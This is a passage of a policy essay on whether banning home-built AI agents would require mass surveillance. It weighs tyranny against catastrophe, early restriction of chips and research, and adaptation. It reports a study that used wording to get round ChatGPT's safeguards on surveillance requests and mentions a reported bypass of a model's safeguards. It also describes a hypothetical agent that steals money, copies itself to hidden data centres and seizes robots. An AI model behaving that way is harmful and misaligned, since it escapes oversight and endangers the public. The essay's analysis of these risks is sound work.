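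| Loss from tyranny compared with catastrophe | Largest added yearly risk of tyranny, ignoring ordinary costs |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.8 points |
| Equal | 0.9 points |
| Twice as large | 0.45 points |
| Ten times as large | 0.09 points |

Over fifty years, a country at the limit of 0.9 points a year would reduce its chance of a catastrophe from about 39% to about 5%, but take on an additional 36% chance of tyranny. This assumes the system prevents nine in ten catastrophes, and cameras and tags may do much worse against agents on home computers. If the system reduced the yearly risk of catastrophe only to 0.5%, the limit would be 0.5 points, counting tyranny and catastrophe as equally bad.

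Nobody can measure the terms well. No home-built agent has caused a catastrophe, so r₀ depends on guesses about how many people would build one, what it could do and how well defences would hold. There is more historical evidence on tyranny, but little of it applies, because no past government had AI systems able to watch everyone at once. Comparing countries also helps little. Governments that already want to control their people are more likely to build surveillance, so a correlation between surveillance and tyranny would not show which caused the other. Estimates may also be biased, since security agencies benefit from high estimates of catastrophic risk and secrecy hides some abuses.

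Catastrophe and tyranny could also lead to each other. Bostrom notes that surveillance might make leaders either more or less likely to make foolish decisions about dangerous technologies. He also thinks stronger control at home could make war between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have relied on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations.

How long a tyranny lasts may matter more than how often one begins. Suppose a free country has a 0.2% chance each year of falling under a tyrant, so that freedom lasts 500 years on average, and the average tyranny lasts 20 years. In the long run, the country spends about 4% of its time under tyranny. If surveillance leaves the 0.2% unchanged but lengthens the average tyranny to 1,000 years, that share rises to two-thirds. Surveillance has then done enormous harm even though the added risk in the inequality is zero,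 and the harm appears only in T. If tyrannies never ended, even a tiny yearly risk would eventually lead to permanent tyranny.

The case for surveillance depends partly on whether civilization could recover from the disaster it is meant to prevent. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well short of extinction, and civilization might recover from a disaster of that size, so a permanent world tyranny could easily be the greater loss. But if a single agent could kill everyone, that loss would be permanent too, and most people would probably prefer a tyranny that might one day end. Two people can therefore agree on how likely disaster and tyranny are and still disagree about surveillance, because one expects the disaster to cause extinction and the other expects it to be terrible but survivable.

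### Whether nearly everyone condemns agents

Bostrom argues for a narrow power, the capacity to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that "a very large supermajority" of the population strongly disapproves of. He adds that domestic stakeholders, weighted by their power, should disapprove just as widely and strongly. He supports other increases in state power only so far as they help to create this capacity. Destroying a city clearly meets the condition, and because almost nobody wants to do it, an honest majority loses nothing when the state makes it impossible.

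The vulnerable world hypothesis directly supports near-perfect surveillance only for preventing acts that most people and the country's powerful stakeholders strongly disapprove of. Building an AI agent is not such an act today. Many people use agents for everyday chores and regard them as useful and harmless, and the companies that sell the software and computers to run them are among the country's most powerful stakeholders. The hypothesis therefore does not directly support using such surveillance to enforce a ban on all agents.

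A narrower ban comes closer to meeting Bostrom's condition, because nearly everyone would condemn releasing an agent that was likely to kill millions. But enforcers have to intervene before the release, when they would see a person downloading a model and connecting it to some tools. That looks like ordinary life, which makes the condition harder to apply. A careless builder may also sincerely think the agent is safe, and so may his neighbours.

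If a home-built agent destroyed a city's water supply or power grid, 99% of voters might come to see private agents much as they see private bombs. That would meet the condition, but only after the first disaster. If a government extended its surveillance system from mass-casualty weapons to agents before then, it would be widening the system's purpose in just the way Sanchez feared. A constitution could require something like a nine-tenths vote before officials added any new target. That would protect unpopular minorities fairly well, and a ban on agents would probably fail the vote.

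The condition does not rule out every ban. Governments enforce tax and planning laws that many people dislike with audits and fines, and they tolerate a lot of evasion. A ban on agents could rest on an ordinary majority in the same way. But the condition does not support combining a controversial ban with a system that lets nobody break it. Surveillance works the same way whether 99% of people condemn an act or only the ruler does, so a system that can suppress the first kind of act almost perfectly can do the same to the second.

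### What Bostrom advocates and what his critics fear

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom is recommending mass surveillance. The question came up in a dispute over *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised how scholars study threats to humanity. Bostrom's text does not recommend it. He presents his argument as one reason for it, to be weighed against others, and suggests starting with limited steps such as better monitoring of biology laboratories. But his critics have a point about emphasis. In the policy summary at the start of his paper, he tells governments that a general defence would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and gives none of the arguments against it. He also remarks that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower imposing order on everybody else in an emergency would in theory be enough. A hurried official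 could easily conclude that Bostrom recommends mass surveillance.

Borders, in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, argues that Bostrom's plan fails because nobody can regulate the regulators. He accepts that people like a lonely engineer making a deadly germ in his garage are dangerous. But he writes that states have committed all the largest mass killings, and that politics attracts arrogant and ruthless people. He argues that even if a wise leader receives the power first, somebody worse will eventually inherit it. Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also opposes Bostrom's remedies, in defence of liberty and open technological progress.

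Borders relies partly on an unproven claim that research funded by American officials caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and his essay is stronger without it. The historical record of state killing is a good reason to set T high. It is weaker evidence about which danger will be greater in future, because individuals in the past had no means of killing millions, and Bostrom asks what happens if individuals acquire them. Borders proposes reducing the number of people willing to use violence. That would be welcome, but Bostrom's arithmetic on the apocalyptic residual suggests that even halving their number might not reduce the danger much.

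Ćirković suggests that surveillance might enlarge what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of this group, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death and is later sent to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković worries that expanded surveillance could radicalise more people even if the government meant well. He therefore wants states to work to prevent totalitarianism as a way of reducing catastrophic risk, and presents this more as an addition to Bostrom's framework than as a rejection of it.

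This mechanism is plausible, though a novel is poor evidence for how often it happens, and Ye's main collaborator in the book is an American radicalised by environmental ideology. In the earlier example, five of the capable builders belonged to the residual, and enforcers had to stop about 96% of attempts. If resentment of the surveillance doubled that number to ten, enforcers would have to stop about 98%, halving the share they could let through. The obvious way to achieve that would be even more surveillance.

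### Falling costs of control

High costs have protected people from surveillance as much as laws have. In his 2013 post, Sanchez quotes US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito, who said in a case about GPS tracking that police in the past "simply could not" secretly record a car's every movement for a long period. AI weakens that protection by doing work that once took large numbers of analysts and engineers.

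*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how readily a public chatbot helps with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent ChatGPT 110 requests through its ordinary website without logging in. The requests fell into seven categories, including camera networks, profiling individuals, writing monitoring software and planning automated surveillance. Half were plain instructions, and the other half used wording meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards. A human reader judged whether each answer gave substantive help.

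ChatGPT gave such help in 73 of the 110 cases, 33 of the 55 plain ones and 40 of the 55 others. It helped most often when a request combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12 cases) and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). Some answers opened with a refusal but then described the system. Hussain also cites a report in which OpenAI said it had banned accounts, which it attributed to China, for using ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests on social media.

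The study is limited evidence on cost because Hussain recorded whether the chatbot helped, but did not test whether the designs worked or how much time they would save someone with a search engine. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error on a single product, so the percentages do not describe requests in general. One person made the main judgments, although two other AI models made the same judgments in 84.5% to 95.5% of cases. Some requests could have come from a company with a lawful reason to ask. Hussain accepts that much of the information is already available, though scattered, and that a skilled engineer would not need the help, but thinks a state with little technical capacity might gain a meaningful advantage.

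If that is right, the risk of tyranny is rising whether or not anyone builds a protective system. This slightly strengthens Bostrom's reply about calm projects, because the inequality includes only the risk that the system adds. But a tyrant needs much more than good advice about cameras. He must also buy and install them, hire people to run them and obtain the legal power to put them in private homes. If a standby system already existed, he would have all of that when he took office.

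## Restricting early or adapting: two ways to avoid mass surveillance

The case for monitoring the whole population has three premises. Millions of people will eventually be able to build a banned agent. One such agent could do irreparable harm, so the state must stop almost everyone who tries. And the state can do that only by watching everyone.

Some people deny the first premise. They agree that the number of capable builders is growing, but think governments can stop this growth by restricting AI while builders are still few. Others expect the growth to continue but deny the second premise. They think society can adapt so that an agent in the wrong hands does limited damage and the state can tolerate some failures. Both groups want to keep the state out of private homes, and each has good reasons to doubt the other's plan.

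### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks governments to preserve their ability to stop AI development later, whether or not they want to stop it now. He assumes they would use something like the draft treaty described earlier, which limits training and keeps large clusters of chips under inspection. He lists 15 developments that could make such a treaty unworkable, sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

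| Group | What could go wrong | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing or new chips, or someone defeats the monitoring | Difficult for lost chips; defeated monitoring is reversible |
| Training limits | Training spreads over many small sites, methods improve, a new kind of AI needs far less compute, or limits on research fail | Almost impossible for better methods and new kinds of AI; difficult for the rest |
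| Dangerous models | Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can run without human help | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspections or won't punish violations, or the balance of power shifts | Difficult for dependence and shifts of power; the rest are reversible |

Everything Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involves knowledge or files. Nobody can make researchers around the world forget a better training method, or prove that every copy of a file is gone. By contrast, a company can lose its political influence, and inspectors can hunt for hidden chips, though at great expense.

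He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help people develop a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that was very good at AI research would therefore count even if it could do no other harm.

Once somebody releases a dangerous model, the treaty stops working, because people can run the model on clusters too small for inspectors to watch. Governments would then need something close to the mass surveillance that early restriction is meant to avoid.

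Even an unreleased model is hard to control. Developers train a model on many chips at once and save intermediate versions, so ordinary training leaves copies in many places. Someone might also recover the weights from secure hardware by measuring physical traces of its activity, and the developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. A government that destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival. Barnett concludes that governments need to prevent such models from being trained.

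He doubts anyone will recognise the last chance to act before it passes. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to tell whether a system could start a dangerous cycle of AI research on its own. Governments may recognise a threshold only after crossing it, so he advises them to act early. The same uncertainty weakens his case a little, because they may already have crossed the threshold without knowing it. If a published model is already good enough to power a dangerous agent, chip tracking will not undo its release.

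Barnett's recommendations are much milder than a ban. Governments would:

- locate existing AI chips and crack down on smuggling;
- keep chip production concentrated, partly through export controls on the machines that make chips;
- pay for research on devices that can tell what a chip is doing and withstand attack by a hostile state;
- require companies to report their models' capabilities, accidents and stocks of hardware, and possibly place permanent inspectors in laboratories, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants;
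- exchange information with rivals, such as the locations of large data centres.

None of this would stop anyone from training a model. It would mainly affect chip makers and large companies, although Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers towards cloud services would make it harder for a hobbyist to own an AI chip. The package imposes a fairly light burden for a precaution against a danger that may not materialise, but the burden would become heavy if a government used the option it had preserved.

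### What it costs to keep builders few

Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a safe limit of 16 unmonitored chips falls below one within three years. If research limits slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year, the safe limit would reach one chip after about ten and a half years. At a factor of 1.1, it would take about 29 years.

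Early restriction therefore keeps the first premise false only while the research limits hold. Researchers could move to a country that refused to enforce them. A state could run a secret programme and turn inspectors away from it, as it might from a military data centre. Limits on human researchers would also achieve little if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how much research to restrict. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while companies continue to develop AI slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

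One reader of the scenario thought this openness could be fatal. If researchers found and published a much more efficient method, people might be able to build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted the government to treat advanced AI research like military radar or nuclear weapons design and share it only with researchers who had passed a security check. Someone replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Both points seem right. Secrecy would slow the growth in the number of people able to build such an AI, but it would also leave voters dependent on officials for evidence that the restrictions were still necessary.

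The plan tries to slow the discovery of better methods while letting the supply of chips in declared data centres grow. A contributor to *Additional research for Plan A* explains that a secret project can copy a published method but can't copy chips. Someone who worked on the scenario preferred the reverse, restricting chips heavily and letting research continue at the slower pace a chip shortage would impose. He thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. For a ban on agents, slowing the discovery of better methods looks more useful, because they make the chips people already own more dangerous.

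Letting chips accumulate is also dangerous. *Plan A*, the project's list of suggestions for further work, reports an objection by Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly redirect the chips to the forbidden research, and AI might then advance faster than it would have without an agreement. A treaty that gains ten years and then fails suddenly could leave the world worse off than no treaty, unless people use that time to prepare.

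The agreement might also never come about. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a voluntary halt more an aspiration than a viable plan. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and each side would continue in secret because it expected the other to. The paper predicts that states will instead restrain one another through threats of sabotage. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals could corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres.

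Barnett agrees that verification is essential, and most of his recommendations are meant to make it possible. Their criticism therefore applies more to a promise to stop than to his plan. Sabotage is also a poor substitute for a treaty once there are many builders. It may deter a government with one large data centre, but no country can bomb thousands of foreign firms, let alone millions of homes.

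A long restriction also becomes harder to defend politically. Barnett expects people to rely on AI at work and as a companion, investors to bet on further progress, and companies to lobby against limits. A government that expects a ban may buy chips in advance to keep an unmonitored stock. Barnett hopes to reduce the opposition by letting people keep using existing models. That would help, but each year without a disaster would make the restriction look less necessary to many voters, even if the restriction had prevented one.

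### Nonproliferation against a moving target

Hendrycks and colleagues would also restrict who can get dangerous AI, to keep it from terrorists and small hostile states. They call this policy nonproliferation. Governments would license the sale of advanced chips, track each chip, and have it disable itself if it crossed a forbidden border. Companies would guard the weights of dangerous models against theft by terrorists and leaks by their own staff. Developers would train public models to refuse dangerous requests, while giving verified researchers fuller access.

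Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium, since both come from difficult industrial processes and determine how much a builder can do. Toner uses uranium to make the opposite point. In her version, bombs need less and less of it as technology improves. Their comparison works for the most advanced systems, which still take vast numbers of chips. Hers fits a ban on agents better, because the ban applies to a fixed level of ability, and systems at that level keep getting cheaper to build.

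She accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation, agreeing that AI could soon make mass attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, that nobody can reliably prevent them at present, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She rejects the conclusion that strict, indefinite limits on access are the only solution. She thinks that after the first couple of years, such limits would have to become more invasive while stopping fewer people. But she criticises supporters of open models who stop at that objection, because showing that a policy would fail doesn't reduce the danger.

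Hendrycks and colleagues say that self-disabling chips would reduce smuggling without ending it, and that protecting weights from the most capable states is unrealistic. This leaves a serious gap, because a state that stole a dangerous model could publish it. They reply that great powers share an interest in keeping such models from terrorists, and point out that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. The precedent is encouraging, but the Chinese government currently lets companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models. The shared interest in restricting models would have to become much more obvious to change that.

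### Adaptation buffers

Toner's alternative starts from the delay between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. She calls this delay an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know roughly what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare.

For cyberattacks, she suggests teaching the operators of power grids and water systems what to expect and helping them rebuild their security. Software companies could use the best models to strengthen widely used programs before attackers get equivalent ones, and governments could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests screening DNA orders, watching for new diseases, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as examples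 of how much effort is needed.

A buffer lasts longer if developers postpone the release of open models, so that it ends later, or if researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that it starts sooner. When she wrote, companies were already testing whether their models helped novices make known pathogens, and she thought the results were clear enough to say the buffer for that ability had begun.

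Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a buffer. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was too good at cyberattacks. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could get ahead before others had equivalent models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the leaders by six to nine months. On that estimate, the buffer would end between October 2026 and January 2027.

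Six to nine months is very little time to repair a country's computers. Suppose defenders can secure 30% of the remaining weak systems each year. They would secure about 16% of the weak systems in a six-month buffer and about 66% in three years. Mythos may have made flaws easier to find, but people still have to fix them, and the Stimson Center points out that those who repair software already can't keep up with the flaws reported to them.

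Toner admits that buffers may prove too short. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Several dangers might also arrive together, along with economic disruption and a conflict between major powers. She still thinks it is better to use whatever time there is than to focus on limiting access.

### Avoiding, blocking and repairing harm

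Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a more general account of adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them from measures that reduce the harm those capabilities do. Climate policy similarly divides into cutting emissions and building sea walls. They expect the first kind of measure to become less practical as training gets cheaper, and they cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

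They describe harm as a sequence in which somebody uses an AI system dangerously, this causes some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can intervene before each step, by making the dangerous use harder or less attractive (avoidance), by stopping it from succeeding (defence), or by limiting the damage afterwards (remedy).

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. To discourage the attempt, countries could agree to prosecute cyberterrorists wherever they are and get better at spotting intruders. Operators could use AI to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. Hospitals could install backup generators, and cities could rehearse restarting the grid, so that a successful attack would cause disruption instead of many deaths.

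Measures like these can reduce the risk further when combined. In an earlier calculation, 5 million builders together made an average of five attempts a year. Keeping the yearly chance of a catastrophe at about 1% required that no more than one attempt in 500 led to one. Suppose avoidance prevents 80% of attempts, defences block 95% of those that remain, and remedies keep 80% of successful attacks from becoming catastrophes. The share of attempts leading to a catastrophe would then be 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500. If avoidance prevented only half the attempts and defences blocked only 90%, with remedies unchanged, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 5%.

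In the better case, no single layer has to be nearly perfect, and none requires the state to know what people run at home. But the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. An agent clever enough to get past a power company's defences may also know how to disable the backup generators.

Adaptation also has to become more effective as the number of builders grows. If that number rises from 5,000 to 5 million and nothing else changes, each attempt must become a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe to keep the overall risk the same. Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation needs deliberate planning, money and capable institutions, and that AI may develop too quickly for society to adapt in time. Society took decades, for example, to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood.

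It is hard to tell how well society is adapting to AI. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators such as how quickly organisations install security updates and how large their stocks of medical supplies are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current efforts to make society more resilient to AI are uneven and largely untested, so a government that relied on adaptation today could not be sure how well it would work.

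### Whether controls keep expanding

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object to relying on a single barrier. If the main protection is that dangerous models are expensive to train, one discovery that makes training cheap removes it. The damage will be greater if governments have spent the intervening years guarding that barrier and neglecting other defences. Many separate defences don't fail all at once, and they also work against attacks that don't involve AI.

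They expect a government that depends on restriction to keep extending it. The government might begin by testing new models, then restrict open-weight models, then require approval for each release, and eventually limit where researchers may travel. Rules for AI would need rebuilding every few years, unlike the rules against nuclear weapons, which took decades to build. The next powerful technology would bring similar demands.

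The reaction to Mythos gives this prediction some support. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic voluntarily restricted the model in April 2026. On 2 June, an executive order arranged for the federal government to screen selected models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards in a public version called Fable, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. In about nine weeks, the controls had gone from one company's voluntary restriction to a government prohibition. The administration was also in a public dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so safety may not have been the only motive.

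Kapoor and Narayanan's own history includes controls that were narrowed or dropped. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a US senator proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also eventually gave up its restrictions on encryption. Legislatures and courts can therefore scale back controls, at least while the feared disaster doesn't happen. But the falling cost of building an agent would cause a ban on agents to expand, and neither of those cases involved anything similar.

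They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm is evident, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. A ban on agents would do the first two. It could avoid the third if a legislature passed it after open debate, which is a good argument against imposing the ban by emergency decree.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done little to adapt because adaptation requires many agencies, companies and local authorities to work together, which the US federal government is bad at. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler, since a president can do it alone and it seems fair to burden the companies that create the risk. This explanation is convincing, but it also counts against their proposal, because a plan that depends on better government may fail for the same reasons that governments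 have adapted so little. The Stimson Center notes that the administration has proposed cutting the budget of the main US cybersecurity agency by $700 million for 2027.

### Where defences may lose

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in the cases that matter most. An engineered virus can spread before anyone develops a vaccine, and many ordinary viruses still have no cure. In software, a defender has to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one. But the software that runs power and water systems may go years or decades without updates, because the systems can't stop running or the company that wrote the software has closed.

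Kapoor and Narayanan reply that cybersecurity has survived similar shocks. When malicious programs first spread through the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. People responded with better browsers and operating systems, payments for reporting flaws, and automated tests. Some tools that anyone can download for free have long been far better than any human at searching programs for flaws. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do.

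The two sides are closer than they seem. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can withstand attacks much better. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They disagree about whether money and effort could fix those weak systems before attackers get capable models. The answer probably differs by field. A town with enough money can replace old software in a few years, but no amount of funding guarantees a quick vaccine against an unfamiliar virus.

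Adaptation is harder if the danger comes from the agent itself. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that one person who released a capable agent without safeguards could cause a permanent loss of human control. They describe an agent that steals money online, pays for copies of itself in scattered data centres, and eventually takes over robots to spread biological weapons. Toner's argument does not cover such risks. She writes that people have a lot of experience with dangerous tools in criminals' hands but none with machines smarter than themselves, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would work against such machines.

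That exclusion matters because many supporters of a ban fear this kind of agent. Her case against indefinite nonproliferation is strong where the worry is misuse, but it leaves their main reason for the ban largely unanswered. Bernardi and colleagues discuss loss of control, but in their example companies, governments and armies gradually hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more efficient. Their suggestions include requiring human approval for important decisions, as a defence, and removing harmful systems from their positions, as a remedy. An institution can do that with a system it employs, but not with an agent that has copied itself to computers nobody has identified.

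Still, many defences work no matter who is behind an attack. When a water company repairs its software, both escaped agents and criminals find it harder to break in. Barnett also accepts that some self-copying agents might spread widely but be far too weak to cause large-scale harm. So adaptation may be enough for agents somewhat more capable than today's. It is much less reassuring against an agent that could outthink all the defenders together, because they would have to prepare for attacks they could not imagine. For someone who thinks such agents are close and that a home computer will soon be able to run them, early restriction remains the only serious way to avoid both disaster and mass surveillance.

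### Combining restriction and adaptation

The two sides want many of the same things in the short term. Toner supports delaying the release of new open models and accepts that export controls can slow the spread of the largest computing clusters. Kapoor and Narayanan say that testing models before release could give defenders more time. The Stimson Center, which strongly prefers openness, concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Barnett would allow people to keep using existing models.

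If a temporary limit were about to end before the defences were ready, supporters of restriction would extend it, while supporters of adaptation would worry that governments would keep extending it. One way to settle this in advance is to tie a model's release to the state of society's defences, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) does. It weighs a model's dangerous abilities, the people who might misuse them and the setting in which they could do so against society's capacity to withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to release this year might therefore be acceptable in two years if defences improve.

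This gives both sides something to work towards, but it needs reliable measurements that don't yet exist. A government could also keep finding society unready, perhaps to please companies that want to avoid competition from open models. And if a country cuts its security budget after a model's release, its defences weaken while the model stays available.

Temporary limits help most if defenders use the time well, and the best current models could assist them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest giving these models to defenders first, so that they find and repair flaws faster than attackers with older models can exploit them. This is a modest version of Drexler's hope, described earlier, of building defences with AI services before dangerous agents exist. A ban on agents need not forbid such services, because someone could ask one to examine a hospital's software and suggest repairs without giving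 it any lasting goals.

A full halt to training better models would interfere with adaptation, because defenders' lead depends on the leading models continuing to improve. If governments froze the frontier while others caught up, attackers would eventually have models as good as the defenders'. A halt would prevent new dangers from appearing, which might well be worth more than preserving the lead, but defenders would have to make lasting repairs before that lead ran out. A slowdown would preserve more of the lead than a halt, but would let new dangerous abilities arrive.

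Governments can also control dangerous materials rather than software. Someone who learns from an AI model how to make a pathogen still has to buy the ingredients and equipment and acquire the practical skill to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of DNA orders, tracking of access to dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to get past the controls. Toner also wants DNA screening, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a model for AI safeguards. Screening would work as well against an escaped agent ordering DNA as against a person.

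Controls on materials challenge the third premise of the case for surveillance, that only a system that watches everyone can stop millions of potential builders. A few suppliers can refuse dangerous orders from anyone in the world without learning what is on a customer's computer. But this works only for harms that depend on something scarce, and a cyberattack may need only a computer and an internet connection. If machines for making DNA became cheap enough to keep at home, governments would have too many potential builders to police in biology, as they now expect to have in AI.
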